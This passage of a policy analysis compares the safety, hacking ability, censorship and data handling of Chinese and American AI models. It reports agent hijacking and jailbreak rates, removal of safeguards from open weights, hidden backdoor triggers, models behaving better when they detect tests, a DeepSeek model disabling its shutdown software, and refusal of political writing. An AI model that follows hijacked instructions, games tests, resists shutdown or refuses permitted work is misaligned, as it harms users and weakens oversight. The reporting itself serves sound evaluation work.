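For now, Beijing still allows open releases. But the draft weakens one of the main attractions of Chinese AI for countries like Kenya, where officials took the American restrictions on Anthropic as a warning. Z.ai could advertise access without borders in June, but by October the Chinese government was deciding where to limit access.

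### China's reply to Western security objections

Chinese officials reject the idea that their AI exports threaten anyone. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and that no country should perform it alone. Chatham House reports that Xi also warned countries against stretching the concept of national security to put their own interests above others', and interprets this as criticism of the United States.

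In the introduction to its translation of a CNAS report on the dangers of Chinese AI, the Chinese journal 文化纵横 (2026) argues that American "hawks" describe Chinese progress as a threat in order to lobby for suppressing China. The editors point out that the United States has long controlled much of the world's software, payment systems and satellite navigation, and that it restricted Russia's use of some American software after the invasion of Ukraine. In their view, Chinese AI, 5G and solar power alarm Washington because they threaten this monopoly.

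The Commerce Ministry defends its export controls as routine. In published answers to reporters, its spokesperson said the controls target no particular country and follow the practice of other major economies. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), accuses "certain countries" of restricting Chinese research while forcing Chinese companies to hand over technology. Cui argues the controls stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's best work.

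The Chinese reply is persuasive about leverage, since Washington has used chip licences to change what Egypt, Malaysia and the UAE buy, but it is weaker on safety. American commercial motives don't make Chinese safeguards stronger, and Chinese officials no longer dismiss the danger as something the US made up. The ministry justifies its draft partly by warning that AI that can write malicious code could help attackers damage critical infrastructure.

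## Are Chinese models easier to misuse than American ones?

Most published tests have found leading Chinese models easier to misuse than closed American models such as Claude and GPT-5.5. The Chinese models refuse fewer dangerous requests, and attackers get past their refusals more often. But Chinese labs differ widely, and some newer models do much better than DeepSeek's did in 2025. Part of the danger comes from publishing the weights, because people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model made in any country.

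### Capability, refusal and resistance

Capability is how much harm a model could help someone do. Refusal is how often it turns down harmful requests made openly. Resistance is how well its safeguards hold up when someone tries to defeat them. A model can do well on one and badly on another. A weak model that answers everything may be fairly harmless, while a strong model that refuses every open request is dangerous if attackers can easily get around the refusals.

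Attacks take two main forms. In jailbreaking, a user words a request so that the model answers it even though its safeguards should block it. The victim is usually someone else. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of the user. A Kenyan bank whose agent reads customers' emails should worry mainly about hijacking, while a police force is more likely to worry about criminals jailbreaking a model.

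The results also depend on where the safeguards are. A ministry that downloads an open model gets the refusals that were trained into it, but not the filters that a developer can run on its own servers.

### DeepSeek in 2025

The best-known figures come from an evaluation that CAISI, the US government's testing body, published in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, of which only gpt-oss has open weights. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's API. The results therefore don't reflect the effect of any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

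CAISI tested the models with openly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreaking technique. NIST reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

When CAISI tested hijacking in a simulated environment, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

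NIST's announcement gives this twelvefold ratio without the underlying rates. Since DeepSeek's rate can't exceed 100 percent, the American average was at most about 8 percent. But rates of 12 and 1 percent would give the same ratio as 96 and 8 percent. A company might accept a DeepSeek agent with a 12 percent rate for some tasks, but it could hardly use one with a 96 percent rate for anything.

In 2025, DeepSeek's models were more likely than American ones to comply with a criminal's requests, but they were less capable of doing harm. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1 did.

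DeepSeek has since released newer models, so these figures describe the situation in 2025. They still matter to anyone running an old copy, because downloaded weights don't update automatically.

### How well can Chinese models hack?

Governments have tested Chinese models more thoroughly for hacking than for any other dangerous ability. In July 2026, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly examined Kimi K3 days before Moonshot released its weights. They published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

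One test gave the model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model had to build an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to attack a system. It scored points for partial progress, and a full exploit would let an attacker run any code on the target. The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

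| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for building exploits | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits in 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had managed it in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own once somebody gave it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the target that was built in deliberately.

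K3 came close to the American frontier on general tests, so its weakness at hacking is surprising. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have learned little about exploits from those outputs. A simpler explanation that also fits the results is that Moonshot put less effort into training K3 for hacking.

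Chinese models have been catching up with older American ones quite quickly. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. CAISI estimates a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek's V4, but that figure also covers science, mathematics and general programming.

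Z.ai then narrowed the gap with GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. Anthropic tested it on 100 tasks from an internal benchmark, and Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the results. GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 percent of trials, compared with 6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in any trial. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may gain if governments see open Chinese models as dangerous, but it had little commercial reason to exaggerate how close a rival had come to Mythos.

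Moonshot made a similar jump with Kimi K3.1 Pro. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5, an American model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. On one network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts are too few to say which is better. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

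*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42 each. Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model, and UK AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same. Even so, anyone with enough computing power can now download a model with hacking skills that only closed models had in June. Models' limited capability protects people much less than it did in 2025, so it matters more whether they refuse harmful requests.

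### Do newer Chinese models refuse?

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of UK AISI's hacking tasks.

These tests can't show whether an American model would have refused. The testers wanted to know the most each model could do, so they switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models in the K3 tests. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) points out that they did the same with Mythos 5 but ran K3.1 Pro as released. Customers normally use the American models with those safeguards on.

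CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) allows a better comparison. For the tests of refusal and resistance, CAISI used GPT-5.5 and several versions of Opus with the safeguards that the public gets. It ran GLM-5.2 without extra filters, as a company hosting it for itself might. GLM-5.2's results varied a great deal between tests:

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
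| 10 exploit-building tasks with no stated criminal purpose | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered fewer than other Chinese models, but far more than the American ones |
| Hijacking with 31 publicly known attacks | No attack succeeded |
| Hijacking with attacks tailored to the model | Held out longer than other open models, but less long than the closed American ones |

The hijacking result is much better than DeepSeek's in 2025. Jailbreaks also often made GLM-5.2's answers to malicious requests less detailed, leaving those answers of little use to an attacker. The biology result is more worrying, though CAISI measured how often and how fully the model answered, not whether its answers were correct.

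SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This differs from CAISI's first result, probably because the two organisations used different kinds of request. CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 also refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks, which stated no such purpose. The model seems to react more to stated bad intentions than to how dangerous the task is.

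Some of that work is legitimate. Security teams build exploits to learn which flaws to fix first, and a model that always refused would be useless to them. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off OpenAI models that tried to hack into it in July 2026. A low refusal rate on exploit-building tasks is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than a low rate on openly criminal requests.

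DeepSeek has improved less than Z.ai. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request, yet 98 to 100 percent of their attacks succeeded. A test of direct requests alone would have missed this weakness. The attacks went through DeepSeek's official API, so any protection the company had added to its own service didn't stop them. The paper reports no results for an American model, and its figures can't show whether DeepSeek's resistance has changed since 2025 because its attacks differ from CAISI's.

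### Differences between Chinese labs

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are both Chinese open-weight models from the first half of 2026. One largely withstood public jailbreaks, while the other failed almost every time. Tests covering more companies show a similar spread.

In November 2025 Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for overseeing AI, measured how often models withstood jailbreaks. The results appear in TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*:

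| Model | Developer's country | Jailbreaks withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | United States | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 | China | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | United States | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | China | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | China | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | China | 42% |
| QwQ-32B (Qwen) | China | 32% |

Two of Alibaba's models are 52 points apart. DeepSeek's score of 87 percent also looks impossible to reconcile with CAISI's finding two months earlier that jailbreaks worked on a DeepSeek model 94 percent of the time. The two tests used different versions, but the choice of jailbreaks probably matters more. A high score shows only that a model withstood the attacks the testers tried, and an attacker needs only one that works.

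Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists using the internet, gave 27 models requests that would help a terrorist if answered, without using any jailbreaks. The models came from the United States, China, France, Canada and the UAE, and 23 had open weights. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that, across nearly 2,500 graded answers, the models fully refused 57 percent of the requests, and about a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a web search would provide.

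Claude, one of America's best closed models, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best in this test, with China's MiniMax close behind. Each model answered only about 90 requests on average, so small differences in rank are unreliable. Tech Against Terrorism plans to compare languages in later rounds. That would be useful in countries such as Kenya and Indonesia, where many people will write to models in languages other than English.

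Broad safety scores can hide these differences. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) compared American and Chinese models on a range of standard tests, and GPT-5.2 came first with an average of 92 percent safe answers. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored especially badly on social bias, at 45 percent, according to the project's web summary, *A Safety Report*. Bias matters to a government that wants to use the model for public services, but a bias score is little help in judging whether a criminal could use Qwen to build a weapon.

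### What do Chinese developers disclose?

Chinese companies publish few safety results that would help a buyer in Cairo or Jakarta choose between these models. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, looked for such results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm found results for 31 models, only nine of which had them at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

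The companies may have tested more models privately. Counting every release since 2021 also makes the record look somewhat worse than it is, because many of them are probably small or specialised models that few people would expect companies to test for bioweapons risks. The article gives no equivalent count for American companies. *Guardrails Under Test* says that AI developers in general test safety privately, against their own standards, and have no duty to publish the results.

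But Chinese companies have also left gaps in the safety results they publish for their most important models. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June 2026, but CAISI notes that the company published no results for the model's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. In August it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and worked with outside security partners.

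Z.ai initially planned to limit the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. It can enforce such limits on its own service, but not on people who have downloaded the weights. The delay gave defenders two weeks to prepare before the model became available to everyone.

Chinese institutions also test models. CAICT, a state research institute, invited companies to register for safety assessments in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. By July, Chinese authorities had begun building a national safety benchmark to deal with problems such as data leaks and invented facts, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*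 (Chen, 2026). Foreign buyers would need to check what a Chinese certificate covers, since at least one Chinese benchmark treats sensitive politics as a safety category.

The most detailed recent criticism of a Chinese model comes from Fangcun AI, a Chinese group whose core members come from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fangcun ran 34 tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model was safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of trials. The figure fell to 2 percent when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

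That test concerns loss of operator control over an agent, which is a different danger from misuse. The model also often seemed to detect that it was being tested, which illustrates a problem for every result here. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to nearly the American level within a few months. The Singapore lab behind that finding scored Claude 4.5 Opus at nearly 80 percent on detecting tests. A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test will look safer than it is, and this could inflate the results of American models as much as those of Chinese ones.

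### Does the danger come from China or from open weights?

Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. Comparing Chinese models with American ones therefore mixes the effect of the developer's country with the effect of releasing the weights. To separate these effects, testers would have to compare Chinese models with Western open-weight ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

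For capability, NIST has published such a comparison, using models from 2025. The scores are the percentage of hacking tasks that each model solved on two benchmarks:

| Model | Type | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | American, closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Opus 4 | American, closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | American, open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Chinese, open | 50.5 | 40.0 |
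| DeepSeek V3.1 | Chinese, open | 36.7 | 40.0 |

The American open model beat DeepSeek on both benchmarks, and beat Kimi on one but lost to it on the other. Someone looking for a free hacking assistant in late 2025 therefore had no strong reason to choose a Chinese model for its skill. That had changed by mid-2026, when the most capable open models were Chinese.

The evidence on resistance to jailbreaks is thinner, but it suggests that openness does not fully explain the differences between models. NIST reported that in 2025 jailbreaks worked 94 percent of the time on DeepSeek and 8 percent of the time on the American models as a group. If the 8 percent is a simple average of four models, including the open-weight gpt-oss, then jailbreaks worked on gpt-oss at most 32 percent of the time. GLM-5.2 and Falcon3 also suggest that developers can build fairly good refusals into open-weight models.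 DeepSeek probably did poorly in large part because it put little effort into safeguards.

Even good refusal training protects an open model only against people who don't modify it, and UK AISI considers such training often easy to undo. Tech Against Terrorism tested two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of the terrorism-related requests. Researchers have already removed the safeguards from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Open models from OpenAI, Meta and Google have the same weakness.

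How much a model's refusals matter depends on the attacker. A teenager using a free chatbot will probably give up or go elsewhere if it refuses. A skilled criminal group can remove the refusals from an open model and run it privately, where no provider can see or ban them, so the model's capability and price matter more to the group than its refusals. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers were discussing GLM-5.2 on their forums within days of its release.

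A model as large as Kimi K3 costs too much for most individuals to run and misuse in private, but a well-funded gang or a state could afford it. A company could also sell access to a copy with its safeguards removed.

None of this fully excuses the Chinese labs. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro knowing that it could not recall the model, which refused none of UK AISI's hacking tasks. American companies with similarly capable models kept them closed. But the risk came from publishing the weights, and an American company that published an equally capable model would create the same risk.

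CAISI has a stake in its safety findings, as it does in its cost comparison. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said its DeepSeek results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Those results showed weaknesses in three DeepSeek models, but did not cover French or Emirati models, or those from other Chinese companies.

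The political interest seems to have affected how officials presented the results more than the results themselves. CAISI's later reports include findings favorable to Chinese companies, such as that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking and that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than a small American rival on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI co-signed the Kimi K3 assessment, and Struppek and colleagues independently found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek.

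CAISI's choice of models to test is harder to defend. Its GLM-5.2 report compares Chinese open models only with closed American ones on refusal and hijacking, though CAISI had already used gpt-oss, an open American model, in 2025. Running the same tests on gpt-oss would show how much of the remaining gap comes from Chinese developers and how much from publishing the weights.

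## Do Chinese models censor, write faulty code or leak data?

Chinese models censor political subjects, most heavily in Chinese, and some of the censorship is in the weights, so it remains in downloaded copies. The evidence on faulty code comes mainly from one experiment, in which DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure programs when a prompt mentioned Tibet or other subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. This was probably a side effect of its training. DeepSeek's app and API send users' data to China, but a copy of the model running on a user's own machines doesn't have to send data anywhere.

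Unlike jailbreaking, these problems mostly affect the users themselves, such as a ministry in Jakarta that wants reliable answers and private records.

### What Chinese rules require of a model

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image, according to Pan and Xu in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, assesses chatbots before companies release them to the Chinese public. A Kenyan company that runs Qwen in Kenya doesn't have to follow these rules, but Qwen's developer probably trained the model with them in mind.

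*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from the Slovak institute CEIAS, explains the assessment. A company submits 2,000 test questions, and its model must either refuse or stay within official positions on at least 90 percent of them. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of the harmless questions. However, companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, so a model that avoids politics too readily can still pass.

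Companies can censor models through filters on their servers or through training, which also affects downloaded copies. *Red Lines*, a CNAS report (Remler, 2026), describes two likely training methods: leaving banned material out of the training text and rewarding the model for approved answers.

Some of this censorship is visible in R1 because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese about 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. On 72 of them, the reasoning discussed the topic but the answer contained none of its key words. They used DeepSeek's API, so a filter outside the model might have been responsible. But the security company CrowdStrike saw something similar when it ran the weights itself. R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a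 religious movement banned in China, sometimes after writing a plan for a complete answer.

### How much do they censor?

CAISI asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and measured what share of the Communist Party's talking points appeared in the answers. NIST reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American ones. CAISI ran the weights itself, as in its security tests, so this censorship is in the models themselves.

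The scores behind the average vary widely by model and language. The American models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 percent, according to Remler. The scores below come from Remler, TechRepublic and NIST. Kimi answered a larger set of questions, so its scores are only roughly comparable with DeepSeek's.

| Model | Released | Party talking points, in Chinese | In English |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 9.3% | 0.9% |
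| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 25.7% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 12% | 5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | about 26% | 7% |

Remler concludes that Chinese models are moving closer to party ideology with each release, and repeats the claim in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The jump from R1 to R1-0528 supports this, but V3.1 came later and scored much lower. The figures also don't show a trend since 2025, because CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost.

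CAISI found very little censorship when it questioned Kimi K2 Thinking in Spanish and Arabic. That is reassuring for an Egyptian ministry using the model in Arabic, at least for questions about China. CAISI's published results don't cover Swahili, Hausa or Indonesian.

Pan and Xu found larger gaps with a different method. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36 percent and Baichuan, an older Chinese model, refused 60 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

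Pan and Xu think the regulations probably caused the refusals, though they caution that their results do not prove it. Decades of censorship have removed much political material from the Chinese internet, so the gap could instead come from training text rather than deliberate censorship. In that case, a model's origin should matter much less when the questions are in English, but Pan and Xu found that origin mattered more than language. The gap also shrank on less sensitive questions, so Chinese models were not simply worse at answering.

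### Answers about other countries

Few people in Nairobi will ask a chatbot about Liu Xiaobo, but Chinese positions also sometimes appear in answers about Kenyan elections or the war in Ukraine, which people there are more likely to ask about.

*Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, a report by the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, gives examples of distorted answers from DeepSeek. When the service asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine, about 80 percent of the answer consisted of Chinese talking points, although the question did not mention China. DeepSeek gave a vague account of the killings in Bucha, then declined to say whether Russia had committed crimes there. These are selected conversations, so they show that the problem exists but not how often it occurs.

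In April 2026, CEIAS tried to measure that by asking four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, including Kenya, Egypt and Indonesia. Claude then graded how far each answer drifted from the country towards China's official positions. The table gives the share of answers on the ten most sensitive topics that drifted substantially.

| Model | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
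| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Whether answers drifted depended on the topic, not the country. Kimi drifted 69 percent of the time when asked in English how a country treats its political opposition, whereas all four models answered questions about food, geography or education normally. Across all 40 topics, about one English answer in ten drifted substantially. The risk is therefore greater for a newspaper that uses Kimi to summarise politics than for a bank that uses it to answer customers.

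CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, whose hosts may add their own instructions, and asked each question only once. A downloaded copy might behave differently. This may partly explain why Kimi looks much more censored in English in this test than in CAISI's, though CAISI also used an earlier version of the model and asked only about China.

The language of a question can also affect the accuracy of the answer. Policy Genome, a non-profit, asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed the Kremlin's claims or contained misleading details, according to Sarah Cook's account of the audit for CEPA, a Washington think tank.

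American models have this problem too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports on research in Nature that compared models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus, probably in part because the models were trained on Chinese state media.

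Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models, most of them American, to write political criticism. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of requests about countries with freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for protest flyers about the Saudi crown prince and all five about the Thai king. Such refusals may matter more to a user in Riyadh or Bangkok than anything DeepSeek leaves out about Tiananmen Square. The study did not find that Beijing had manipulated the American models.

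### Do retrained models keep the censorship?

Many developers use models derived from Chinese ones. One of these, Uganda's Sunflower, gave answers favourable to Beijing about China's political system. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some models Japanese companies retrained from Chinese ones also kept Chinese political positions.

*Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested original and derivative models from ten companies. None was completely free of what the Chinese Communist Party calls information guidance, which means choosing what to tell people as well as what to withhold. CEPA lists Malay, Indonesian, Thai and Hindi among the languages in which traces of guidance appeared. Developers have published versions of DeepSeek that no longer refuse sensitive questions, but Colville and colleagues note that these still gave guided answers.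 Their study is qualitative, however, and complete freedom from guidance is a demanding standard that some American models might also fail.

Global Voices' *DeepSeek and the digital battleground* reports that Colville doubts start-ups in developing countries can remove propaganda that richer companies have struggled with. In a newer and more encouraging experiment, the American company CTGT trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions, according to Albergotti's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (2026). DeepSeek's answer was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, whereas the answer from CTGT's model was that evidence showed they had existed.

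*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports earlier research that found the opposite for R1, whose censorship did pass to models distilled from it. The training material may explain the difference. CTGT designed its model for financial work, so the model probably had few political answers to copy. CTGT also tested distillation, whereas developers who retrain Qwen start from weights already trained to give its political answers, so they have more to remove.

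### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek's code

In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive words in a prompt could raise the rate of severe security flaws in R1's code by up to 50 percent in relative terms. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt contained no extra details and 27.2 percent of the time when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase was 8 percentage points, or 43 percent in relative terms.

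CrowdStrike gave R1 50 programming tasks and added short, irrelevant descriptions of the customer. Some mentioned groups or places sensitive in Beijing, such as Uyghurs, while others mentioned the United States or Islamic State. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model graded the code. A human checked 85 of the answers and found that the grader had identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

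The best-known figure, 27.2 percent, is based on only the 250 answers to one description. It means 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. Among 121 descriptions, a few will have high rates by chance. The finding that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all produced significantly less secure code is stronger evidence, but CrowdStrike doesn't give the rate for each.

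CrowdStrike also tested Western open-weight models, one of which wrote vulnerable code 16 percent of the time without extra details in the prompt, according to Lawfare. But CrowdStrike did not publish the Western models' rates with the sensitive words added, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is specific to R1 and how much comes from putting unusual political details in a prompt. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment.

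CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training led the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association spread to unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment. A version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs often showed an even stronger effect, so distillation may pass the effect on.

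A start-up in Nairobi will rarely use politically sensitive words such as "Tibet" in its prompts. Its larger problem is that nearly a fifth of R1's programs had security flaws even when the prompts contained no such words. The Western model was only slightly better, with flaws in 16 percent of its programs, so the start-up has reason to check generated code whichever model it uses.

### Could a model contain a hidden trigger?

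A developer could also sabotage a model by training it to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Researchers call this a backdoor. Testing reveals a backdoor only if the tester tries the right trigger. A three-word trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could be any of 125 trillion combinations, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 4,000 years.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by the date rather than a phrase, and notes that a region, a topic or a user's account could also be the trigger. Ordinary benchmarks missed the backdoor because they average a model's behaviour over normal use. Anyone who compresses and republishes a model could also add a backdoor, so a user who downloads a repackaged copy has to trust whoever repackaged it as well as the Chinese developer.

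Methods that look for clues to a backdoor's trigger instead of guessing it have had mixed results. Models sometimes repeat parts of their training data, which might expose a trigger. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 random outputs was related to a planted backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examined the weights and found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models. The method failed on all 16 models in which the attacker had planned for it.

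By July 2026, nobody had publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model. Albergotti writes that there had never been solid evidence for the fear. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China warned that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, but their list of findings doesn't include a backdoor.

The lack of evidence for backdoors is only mildly reassuring, because current tests could easily miss one. But Chinese labs have a strong reason not to plant them. Researchers can keep examining published weights for years, and a single confirmed backdoor would probably ruin a lab's business abroad.

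### What data goes to China?

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts", in the translation Remler quotes. A company can't challenge a demand for data in an independent court. The state could therefore obtain data from DeepSeek, but the law isn't evidence that it has done so.

According to its privacy policy in early 2025, DeepSeek stored personal data in China, including users' questions, attached files, and details such as device type and IP address. The security company Feroot found code in DeepSeek's web login page that connected to systems of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, according to Remler.

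Storing data outside China doesn't fully protect it. Remler found that leading Chinese developers reserve the right to share data within the company and promise to comply with lawful government requests. This matters to customers of Alibaba's cloud in Southeast Asia, even if their data stays in the region.

Data protection authorities have mostly objected to the data transfers themselves and have not reported finding espionage. Italy's authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, and that a company affiliated with ByteDance had received the text of their prompts. Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded in June 2025 that the app's transfers to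 China were unlawful because DeepSeek had not shown that the data would get protection equivalent to Europe's. Several governments have also banned the app from official devices.

### American powers over American clouds

If a government uses DeepSeek on Amazon's servers, its data is subject to American law instead. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or order can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even data stored in Jakarta or Nairobi. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress renewed in 2024, let intelligence agencies compel American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person.

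American companies can challenge such demands before independent judges, an important difference from China. But the limits on Section 702 surveillance mainly protect Americans. An Indonesian official whose messages interest an American agency gets much less protection, so even a country that trusts American courts more than Chinese ones can reasonably worry about American clouds.

American cloud providers also do little to check the models themselves. Just Security reports that Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. Under Microsoft's current documentation, customers are responsible for evaluating models the company doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones.

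### What local hosting removes

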